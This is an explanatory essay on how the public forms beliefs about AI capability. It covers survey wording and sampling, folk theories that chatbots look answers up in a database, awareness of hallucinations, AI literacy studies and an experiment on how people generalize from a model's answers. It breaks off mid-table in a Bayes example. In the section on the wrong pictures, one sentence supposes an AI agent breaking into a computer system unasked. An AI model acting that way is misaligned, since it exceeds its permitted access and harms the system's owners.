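# How the public forms beliefs about what AI can do, and what those beliefs do to the debate on AI safety

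## What a belief about AI capability is and how surveys measure it

Public beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are what people outside the field think AI systems can do, how they think the systems work, and what they think the systems will become. Few of these people read test results. Most judge from their own chats with a program such as ChatGPT, from headlines and demonstrations, and from the impression that they are talking to someone. Economists, psychologists and pollsters study these beliefs with surveys and experiments. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, follow this research because voters and legislators decide which rules AI companies must obey.

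A person can believe one thing about what AI can do today and another about what later systems will do. A nurse might believe, as many Americans tell pollsters they do, that a chatbot only looks up stored answers, and also think that AI may soon escape human control. These beliefs are compatible because the first concerns the product on her phone today and the second concerns later systems. She could be wrong about either, and correcting one would not automatically correct the other. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, describes a similar state of mind, in which most people find AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search", while its trajectory terrifies many of them.

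### Kinds of belief

A capability belief is a person's estimate of what an AI system can do now, or will be able to do by a stated date. To measure beliefs about present ability, a pollster might ask: "Out of 100 freelance projects that clients have paid people to do, how many could the best AI complete today to a professional standard?" The nurse's idea about stored answers is strictly a belief about how AI works, but it probably lowers her estimate, since a program that only retrieves text could not do a job that nobody has done before.

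To measure a forecast about AI, a survey has to ask about a specific date. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the AI company Anthropic, asked whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 39 percent of US adults expected that it will. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts expected generative AI to assist 80 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent. At least one of those two groups must be far from correct, but nobody can tell which by testing today's systems, because these forecasts cannot be checked until 2030.

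Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the kind of anthropomorphism in which a person judges that a system thinks, feels or is conscious. A typical survey question is "Do you think that ChatGPT has feelings?" A person could give either answer whether they think ChatGPT is very bad at arithmetic or expect it to outperform every living physicist.

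Trust is a willingness to rely on what a system produces. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026 and asked how often they can trust AI. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*, 76 percent chose "hardly ever" or "only some of the time". Despite this low trust, 51 percent of respondents in the same poll use AI for research, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

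Surveys also ask how people feel about AI, which is different from asking what they think it can do. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Concern must often be a sign that people think AI is capable, rather than that they think little of it. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 percent feared that AI would put people out of work, and 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. AI would have to be very capable to do either.

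Support for oversight, meaning agreement with rules, testing, slowdowns or bans for AI, is a separate attitude. People who disagree about AI's effects can still want much the same thing from the government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July and grouped them by how much they use AI. Among heavy users, 29 percent expected AI to be good for the country and 29 percent expected it to be bad. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent expected a negative effect. Yet 63 percent of the heavy users and 71 percent of the non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

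### Inflated and deflated beliefs

A capability belief is inflated if it is higher than what tests of the systems show at the time, and deflated if it is lower. Suppose a person estimates that a system succeeds at a share *e* of a set of tasks, and testers measure a success rate of *s* on those tasks. The gap is *e* − *s*, which is positive for an inflated belief and negative for a deflated one.

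The freelance question above can be answered with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the company Scale AI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the benchmark has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent attempts each whole project, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

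Suppose the nurse answers "10 out of 100" in October 2025 and gives the same answer for the next thirteen months. The best agent scored 2.5 percent that October, so her belief would have been inflated by 7.5 points. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* listed the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, at 15.8 percent, and her belief would have been deflated by 5.8 points. Anthropic announced the successor, Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and in November it published a score of 41.3 percent for that model, which would make her answer 31.3 points too low.

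The answer also depends on which system she has in mind. In that July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, so her "10 out of 100" slightly overestimated both while underestimating Fable 5. Most people answering a survey about "AI" are presumably thinking of whatever they last used, often a free version, whereas a researcher grading their answers will tend to use the best published score. VandeHei and Allen point out that AI company staff work with models weeks before anyone else sees them, so an insider and an outsider may both report their experience accurately and still disagree.

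Even one model's score on one benchmark depends on how the test is run and graded. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's July score as 16.1 percent. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed the other 22. Testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project and the other models $50. They also gave the agents a second AI that inspected each piece of work as a fussy client would and sent it back for repairs. A user who types one request into a chat window has neither that budget nor the second AI. When the Center tried AI graders in place of human ones, they overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold.

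Unevenness across tasks is an even harder problem, because careful testing can't remove it. In December 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2, in tests before its release, had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step, and this proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, is long and draws on several fields of modern mathematics. In the same month, the top-scoring system on the Remote Labor Index still fell short of a professional's work on nearly three in five ordinary freelance projects. Because AI has no single level of ability, a belief about its capability can be inflated or deflated only about particular tasks, for a particular system, at a particular date, and many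 surveys specify none of these.

### What the wording does

Survey answers have a softness of their own. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research site Our World in Data, put five recent US surveys side by side to see how much the result depended on the question. All five concern liking or expected effects, and none of them capability, but the lesson about wording carries over. Three of them compare most easily:

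| Survey, 2026 | Question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Annenberg, June–July | AI's impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | not offered | 55% |

When pollsters offer a middle answer, more than a third of people choose it, and the positive share shrinks. In the fourth survey, by Gallup, only 9 percent chose the positive answer, as in Pew's. The fifth, by Ipsos, had stronger options, and 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2 percent called it "extremely good". Roser concludes that negative views outnumber positive ones however the question is asked. That seems right, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by about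 eight to five in Quinnipiac's. Both of those polls found a majority with a negative view of AI, but Annenberg's did not.

The middle answer cannot fully explain the difference, because Pew and Annenberg both offer one and almost equal shares of people choose it, yet the negative shares still differ by 13 points. Perhaps people find it easier to admit to being "concerned" than to predict that AI will harm the country. Pew itself got a milder result when it asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years: 16 percent of Americans expected a positive effect and 40 percent a negative one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

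Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement in two separate questions. Texas Scorecard reports that 80 percent of people were very or somewhat concerned and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent must have been both. A question that made people choose between the two would hide this overlap. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll for Elon University, made people choose between two statements, even if they were undecided. It found that 64 percent agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose, and 36 percent agreed that it will free us to find more purpose.

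Changes in question wording can also distort trends. Roser notes that Pew found about two concerned Americans for every excited one in 2021, and more than five in 2026. But in 2021 Pew first gave a short definition, using speech or picture recognition as the example, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs." The new wording may explain some of the change, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

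### Samples and experiments

Roser included only surveys with probability samples, for which a pollster picks people at random from the population. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, and the other four used online panels whose members had been recruited at random, mostly by post. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and some members click through the questions without reading them. As an example of the resulting errors, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed. A larger opt-in sample doesn't fix the problem, because it only adds more of the same kind of respondents.

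With a random sample, one can at least calculate the error due to chance. For a share *p* among *n* people, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here *d* is the design effect, which measures how much precision pollsters lose when they weight answers to match the population. Annenberg's survey had 1,320 people and a design effect of 1.67, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way for a share near one half. For its 253 non-users, the margin is about 8 points. On those figures, chance could explain the 8-point difference between non-users and heavy users in views on regulation, but not the 25-point difference in how many expect a negative effect.

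Annenberg's researchers had also surveyed most of the same people four months earlier. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. Individual answers were less stable. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people don't seem to have firm opinions about AI, and their estimates of its abilities are presumably even less firm.

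The comparisons between polls cannot isolate the effect of a single phrase, because the polls also differ in date, method and subject. To isolate that effect, researchers use a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to see different wording or information. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 177* (2025), for example, contains a flag that randomly assigns each panelist to one of two forms. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the forms.

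Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 people to read an article about AI's latest feats and 500 to read one about gardening, and 66 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second then favor stricter rules. The margin of error on that 6-point difference is also about 6 points, so even an experiment with a thousand people can barely detect an effect of that size. Because of random assignment, an experiment on an opt-in panel can show that the article changed its readers' minds, but without random sampling it can't show how many people in the country favor stricter rules or whether the article would affect the wider public as much.

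Researchers can also mislead themselves and their readers by measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that shows an effect. If an article has no effect and they test it on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The standard defense is pre-registration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis with a public registry before collecting data. Anyone can then compare the plan with the paper. *Human Learning about AI* (2024), a set of experiments on how people form expectations of AI's performance, lists four such entries in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials.

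## What people think happens inside a chatbot: the surveys of 2024 to 2026

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a question. Forty-five percent thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background was writing each answer. Only 28 percent chose the correct description, that the program is "guessing what words should come next" using learned patterns. The institute's analysis concentrated on attitudes, but it published the full dataset, which the education researcher Punya Mishra used in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) to study what people understand.

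In the same survey, 86 percent of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but fewer knew how they learn to write. On that question, 39 percent chose the best answer, that chatbots read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23 percent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates, frequent users and the youngest adults did better on this question.

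Using a chatbot did not help people describe how it answers, though. Among regular users, 27 percent got the question right and 44 percent chose the database, almost the same as the whole sample. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 points. If the regular users are the 30 percent who use chatbots at least sometimes, their margin is nearly 6 points, so the survey could have missed a small benefit of experience but not a large one.

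The 45 percent probably includes people with no firm idea. The four shares add up to 100, so the published figures include no "don't know" answers, and someone picking at random would be right a quarter of the time. Random picking can't explain all the answers, because 25 percent would then have chosen the hidden human too. The wording may also have affected the results, since "guessing" sounds like a poor description of a program that usually gets things right. Many chatbots now run a web search before they answer, so anyone who has seen ChatGPT list its web sources has some reason to choose the lookup.

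In interviews for *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), several participants assumed that a chatbot's answers were summaries of the top search results, while others had no clear idea where the answers came from. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) sorted users' accounts of ChatGPT into "magic", "super searcher" and "stochastic parrot", a nickname for a program that strings words together by probability. People interviewed in the US and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* lacked words for what a chatbot does and used "thinking" and "reading" instead. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists mistaking generation for search as one of the "folk theories" of AI, the informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology.

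In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults to answer in their own words, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, 7 percent images and videos, and 6 percent generative AI or language models. Another 4 percent named the internet or technology in general, and 4 percent gave a negative opinion instead of a technology. Only 3 percent named search engines, so people rarely confuse AI with Google, even if many suppose that a chatbot works like Google. Respondents to a survey that mentions only "AI" may therefore have different things in mind, some thinking of chatbots and others of robots from science fiction.

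The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2026. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Judging by the users in the Searchlight survey, greater familiarity alone will not teach many people how the systems work.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its input is a stretch of text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 90 percent to "Canberra", 6 percent to "Sydney" and 4 percent to everything else. The software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs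 the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until it reaches a token that marks the end of the answer. For a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the model's probability of giving that answer is

P(answer | *q*) = p(*w*₁ | *q*) × p(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × p(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

The billions of numbers come from training. A training program runs the function on an enormous amount of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The finished model does not contain a table of questions and answers.

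If the software picks tokens in proportion to those probabilities, about six runs in a hundred will name Sydney, worded as confidently as the others. Chatbots invent references in the same way. The model produces a plausible surname, then a plausible year, title and journal, and the result can be a correctly formatted reference to an article that nobody wrote. People in the field call such errors hallucinations. A chatbot with a search tool can add real web pages to the input, which makes these errors less likely, but the model still writes the answer token by token.

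"Guessing the next word" describes the procedure correctly, but it can badly mislead people about the results. A model can reliably predict the next line of a correct proof only if its computations somehow track the mathematics. Each token also becomes input for later ones, so a model can work through a long problem in steps, as the Anthropic model that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did, writing one token at a time.

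### What the wrong pictures predict

Someone who believes one of the other descriptions should expect different things from a chatbot. A database returns only what somebody has stored. An entry may be wrong or out of date, but a lookup can't produce an article that doesn't exist or the solution to a problem nobody has solved. A script contains only the lines its writers put there, so a chatbot following one could never take a step they hadn't planned. This affects beliefs about AI agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out the commands they write. If an agent breaks into a computer system unasked, a person who thinks it follows a script would have to conclude that a programmer planned the break-in.

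| Picture of the chatbot | Can it cite a source that doesn't exist? | Can it solve a new problem? | Can it take a step nobody planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a database | No | No | No |
| Follows a script | Only if a writer included one | No | No |
| Hides a human writer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts the next word | Yes | Yes, if training has made it good enough | Yes, if it has tools to act with |

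Oddly, the 6 percent who believe in a hidden human are furthest from the truth about the mechanism and get all three predictions right.

People who think of a chatbot as a database can overestimate it at one task and underestimate it at another. If a pollster asks the nurse who thinks that a chatbot looks up stored answers how many of 100 references from it are to real articles, she should say 100. If asked how many of 100 freelance projects an AI could complete, she should say close to zero, because nobody has stored the finished work. Suppose that 90 of the references are real and that the system completes 41 of the projects, about what Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2. She then overestimates the number of real references by 10 points and underestimates the number of completed projects by about 41. A question about how capable AI is in general would not reveal either error.

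People who picture a chatbot as a database can still think highly of it. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a survey for Elon University, found that 49 percent of US users think the models are smarter than themselves. Some of these users may mean little more than that a model contains more facts than they know, as an encyclopedia does.

### Who expects a chatbot to make things up

Mishra suspects that people who believe in a lookup place too much trust in what a chatbot tells them. That is plausible, but the article doesn't compare the trust of people who chose the database with that of everyone else. Some indirect evidence comes from Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. It asked whether people agreed with eight statements about hallucinations,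 six of which concern what AI does:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a question of fact | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| I have seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
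| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| AI with an internet connection will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |

The other two statements were about the word "hallucinate". Forty-seven percent had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", and 40 percent said they knew what it meant. So more people know that chatbots make mistakes than know the jargon for it. In the Searchlight survey, 51 percent picked the right meaning of "hallucination", while 21 percent thought that the AI creates images in its mind and 18 percent that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Many of those who didn't pick the right meaning may just not have known the term, which weakens Mishra's inference that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Mishra finds it surprising that non-users did slightly better than users, by 52 percent to 49, but chance could easily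 produce a gap that small.

The two surveys also suggest that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database often have some distrust of it. If 45 percent of Americans believe in this lookup, and 68 percent reject the idea that an internet connection stops AI from making things up, at least 13 percent must do both. This is a rough calculation, since different people answered the two surveys. Some people who hold both beliefs may mean "database" loosely, or may never have compared the two.

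People seem less sure about when errors happen. Nearly half of Eom and colleagues' respondents either agreed that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer or took no position. People who know that errors occur may still not look for them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy.

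The Wisconsin survey also included a statement close to the script picture. In that survey, 42 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33 percent disagreed. The share who agreed is twice the share that chose the script in Searchlight's survey, perhaps because the statement also fits the everyday experience of a chatbot that responds only when prompted. Yet 65 percent thought such a system should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, a view that fits poorly with the script picture.

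### AI literacy and the willingness to use AI

In seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who understand AI less are keener to use it. Of the 301 online respondents they asked, 64 percent expected the reverse, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

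In six of the studies, the researchers measured AI literacy with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions, then measured "receptivity", or willingness to use AI, in several ways. One study asked 1,006 US adults whether they would rather have a human or an AI do tasks such as creating a recipe or designing a business plan. For each additional correct answer on the 25-question test, the preference for AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, so ten more correct answers would mean a preference one point lower. The remaining study compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI where AI talent was more common. This is partly because richer countries have more AI talent, but a weaker link remained after the researchers adjusted for human development.

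Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A person who can't see how a program could write a funny story without a sense of humor may feel awe at the story and want more of it. Someone who knows about training data is less impressed. People with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They were also more willing than people with higher scores to give AI tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The reverse was true for tasks that didn't seem to need them, such as checking a news outlet's sources.

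Tully and colleagues also checked whether low scorers are keener to use AI because they think it is more capable. They asked 1,000 people how capable an algorithm is of doing seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. People with lower scores rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but were still slightly more willing to use it. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor guide to what a person thinks it can do.

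Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, questioned how widely the main result applies by reanalysing the only one of the seven studies that asked about past use of real products. In it, 401 online workers reported how often they had used image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Pooling the five tools reproduced the original link. But the link was small for writing assistants alone, and statistically indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for demographics, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. It was strong for the other four tools, where people one standard deviation higher in literacy had about a third lower odds of having tried one.

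The evidence for a difference between the tools is weaker than it looks. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's control variables, the link for writing assistants also became statistically significant. The two estimates were then −0.29 and −0.50, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.07, and a difference of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

Careless answering could also produce much of this pattern. For each of the four less common kinds of tool, between 65 and 78 percent of respondents had never used it, so anyone clicking at random would look like an unusually keen user, and would also fail the literacy test. Random clicks would change the average for writing assistants much less, because the other respondents' answers already covered the whole scale. But carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, since Tully and colleagues found in a study of 234 students that the link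 remained when they dropped everyone who had failed an attention check.

None of these studies shows that learning about AI makes people less willing to use it. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI without teaching them more, so some other difference between high and low scorers could explain their different willingness to use it.

### Does knowing the mechanism make estimates more accurate?

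Many researchers expect people who know more about AI to judge chatbots more accurately. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* argues that users with high AI literacy can spot sources of error early and need to rely less on trust. Some evidence suggests that experience changes how people interpret a bad answer. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer science background or heavy experience of chatbots treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as the program acting on its own, and some came away afraid of AI in general. But people who can correctly explain an error may still not know how often such errors happen.

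Researchers could run a survey experiment to test whether reading about next-word prediction changes how accurately people judge an AI system's abilities. One group would read an explanation of next-word prediction and the other an unrelated text. Everyone would then estimate how many tasks out of 100 a named system can complete, for several kinds of task, and researchers would compare the estimates with measured scores. With an estimate *e*ᵢ and a score *s*ᵢ for each of *k* kinds of task, a person's average error is (1/*k*) × Σ|*e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|. The absolute values stop overestimates for some kinds of task from canceling underestimates for others.

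Experiments that teach people about the mechanism have focused on other outcomes. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) explained text generation to one group and quizzed them on it, but mainly studied which mental capacities people attribute to the models. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a model in training, and the researchers looked at persuasion by AI, trust and self-rated literacy. Tully and colleagues came closer, with both an objective test of knowledge and ratings of capability. But the ratings ran from "definitely incapable" to "definitely capable", and there was no measured performance to compare them with. People who knew more about AI rated it as more capable, and their ratings may have been more accurate or just more generous.

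The benefit of knowing how a model generates text may be limited. A person who has this knowledge can infer that invented references are possible, but not how common they are. The models at the top of the Remote Labor Index produced text by the same basic procedure in October 2025 and November 2026, yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. A person who answered Searchlight's question correctly at both dates could not have inferred that rise from the answer.

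*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that AI literacy programs give the public simple summaries of how well a model is likely to do, because a benchmark result such as 85 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems, means little to an everyday user. The paper does not test this proposal. Without such summaries, most users have to judge a model from the answers they happen to have seen.

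## How people judge a model from a few answers: the human generalization experiment

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to explain a drug interaction and confirms in a reference book that the answer was right. She will probably be more confident that it can explain the next interaction, and perhaps that it can work out a dose. Her opinion of its poetry may not change. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind such revisions the human generalization function. The function takes a question that a model has answered, whether the answer was right, and a new question, and returns a person's estimate of the chance that the model will get the new question right. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of people making such estimates.

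### Why a better model can do worse

Testers normally fix the questions in advance. Let p(*x*) be the share of question *x* in the test, and let t(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if model *f* answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is

Σₓ p(*x*) × t(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Outside a test, people choose what to ask, and they choose partly by what they think the model can do. If h(*x*|*f*) is the share of question *x* among the questions that people give to model *f*, its performance in use is

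Σₓ h(*x*|*f*) × t(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

When one model replaces another, the result changes both because the new model gives different answers and because people ask it different questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying Model 1, people correctly conclude that it can do only arithmetic, and use it only for that. After trying Model 2, they conclude that it can do mathematics in general, and give it all three kinds of problem. If they give it equal numbers of each, it gets 67 percent right. Model 1 gets 100 percent right, although Model 2 can solve every problem that Model 1 can and many more.

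Whether people are worse off with Model 2 depends on how much harm a mistake does. With 100 problems of each kind, Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while Model 1 gives 100 right answers and leaves the calculus to its users. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −*c*, Model 2 scores 200 − 100*c* and Model 1 scores 100, so Model 2 is the better choice as long as *c* is below 1. That is probably true for a student who can check the answers at the back of the book, but *c* is far above 1 for a nurse calculating doses.

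The paper also includes a short proof that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one can answer everything the other can. The better model only has to fail at something, and the weaker one only has to succeed at something. If people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the weaker model scores 100 percent and the better one scores zero. Nobody would choose questions this way, and the proof doesn't show how people do choose them, so the researchers used a survey to find out.

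### What people infer from one answer

The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each of them read a question *x* and estimated the chance that a large language model would answer it correctly. This is the prior belief, b(*x*|*f*). They then saw a different question, *x*′, along with a model's answer to it, and could revise their estimate for *x*. The revised estimate is the posterior belief, b(*x*|*x*′, *f*), and the change is

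Δ = b(*x*|*x*′, *f*) − b(*x*|*f*).

Someone who goes from 60 to 75 percent has a Δ of 15 points. Each respondent received $2.50 for judging 15 pairs. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles designed to be difficult for language models. The survey did not name any model.

In a pilot, the researchers paired questions at random. For most pairs, seeing a model's answer to one question didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. That seems sensible, since a model's answer about a television sitcom says little about its arithmetic. To avoid paying for so many responses that showed no change, the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and in the next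 stage they mostly used the pairs it ranked highly. Because of this selection, the full dataset can't be used to estimate how often people revise their beliefs in everyday use.

In a final check, at least eight people judged each of 492 new pairs of questions. For 43 percent of the pairs, the majority changed their estimate. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the researchers had trained on the earlier responses, predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the chance that a program ranks a random pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69. So people generalize in similar ways, and the text of the questions predicts how they generalize better than the subject does.

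Wrong answers seem to affect people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46 percent chance that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer, and 32 percent after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to think better of a model's chemistry after it correctly answers a basic question about color, but a wrong answer may well make them doubt its chemistry. Explaining their reasoning, one respondent wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Another imagined "a database of regular and already answered questions", much like the 45 percent of Americans who chose the database in the Searchlight survey.

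### Did larger models really do worse?

The researchers then compared these beliefs with the performance of eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about 500 pairs of questions, and scored each belief by

t × b + α × (1 − t) × (1 − b),

where t is 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the posterior belief. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α is the weight on doubt. Someone for whom a mistake costs α times as much as a right answer gains should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). An α of 1 therefore describes a person who wants to be 50 percent sure, and an α of 99 a person who wants to be 99 percent sure. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

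| How sure the person wants to be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scores best when mistakes do little harm and worst when they do very serious harm. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to overuse the models and get worse results.

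That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong, and is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence in those answers. The scores in the last row therefore mean people would be about 61 percent confident in Alpaca's wrong answers and 62 percent in GPT-4's. With 500 pairs, a gap that small could be due to chance. The researchers also divided each score by the total weight of the questions, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes than Alpaca. The table may show that people would be slightly less suspicious of each GPT-4 mistake, but it can't show that GPT-4's mistakes would do them more harm overall.

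Some gap of this kind is almost inevitable. Respondents didn't know which model they were judging, so the model could affect the estimated beliefs only through whether its first answer was right. A better model gets the first question right more often, which makes people more confident about the next one, even when the model will get it wrong. The same would happen with a better doctor. Language models would be different if they failed at things that their successes lead people to expect them to do, but the best evidence for that comes from elsewhere.

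### Why the inference works for people

Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because people learn the single-variable kind first and the harder subject uses it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues more generally that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Similarly, an exam can test students with twenty questions instead of two thousand because those who misunderstand the subject tend to go wrong in familiar ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such an exam is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do.

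Models can fail this condition. After Llama-2 correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, respondents in the human generalization survey became more confident that it could say which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. Llama-2 answered that question incorrectly, even though the narrator stabs somebody in one scenario and a parent takes away a son's games for skipping school in the other. In a small side experiment on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues had people judge both humans and models from single answers. When respondents were confident of a right answer, humans answered correctly more often than models did.

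A made-up example shows how the same reasoning can make beliefs both too high and too low. A teacher thinks that a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students solve 98 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, and weak students solve 80 percent and 10 percent. The teacher watches the student attempt one problem and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

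| What the teacher sees | Chance the student is strong | Expected success, easy problems | Expected success, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 89% | 35% |
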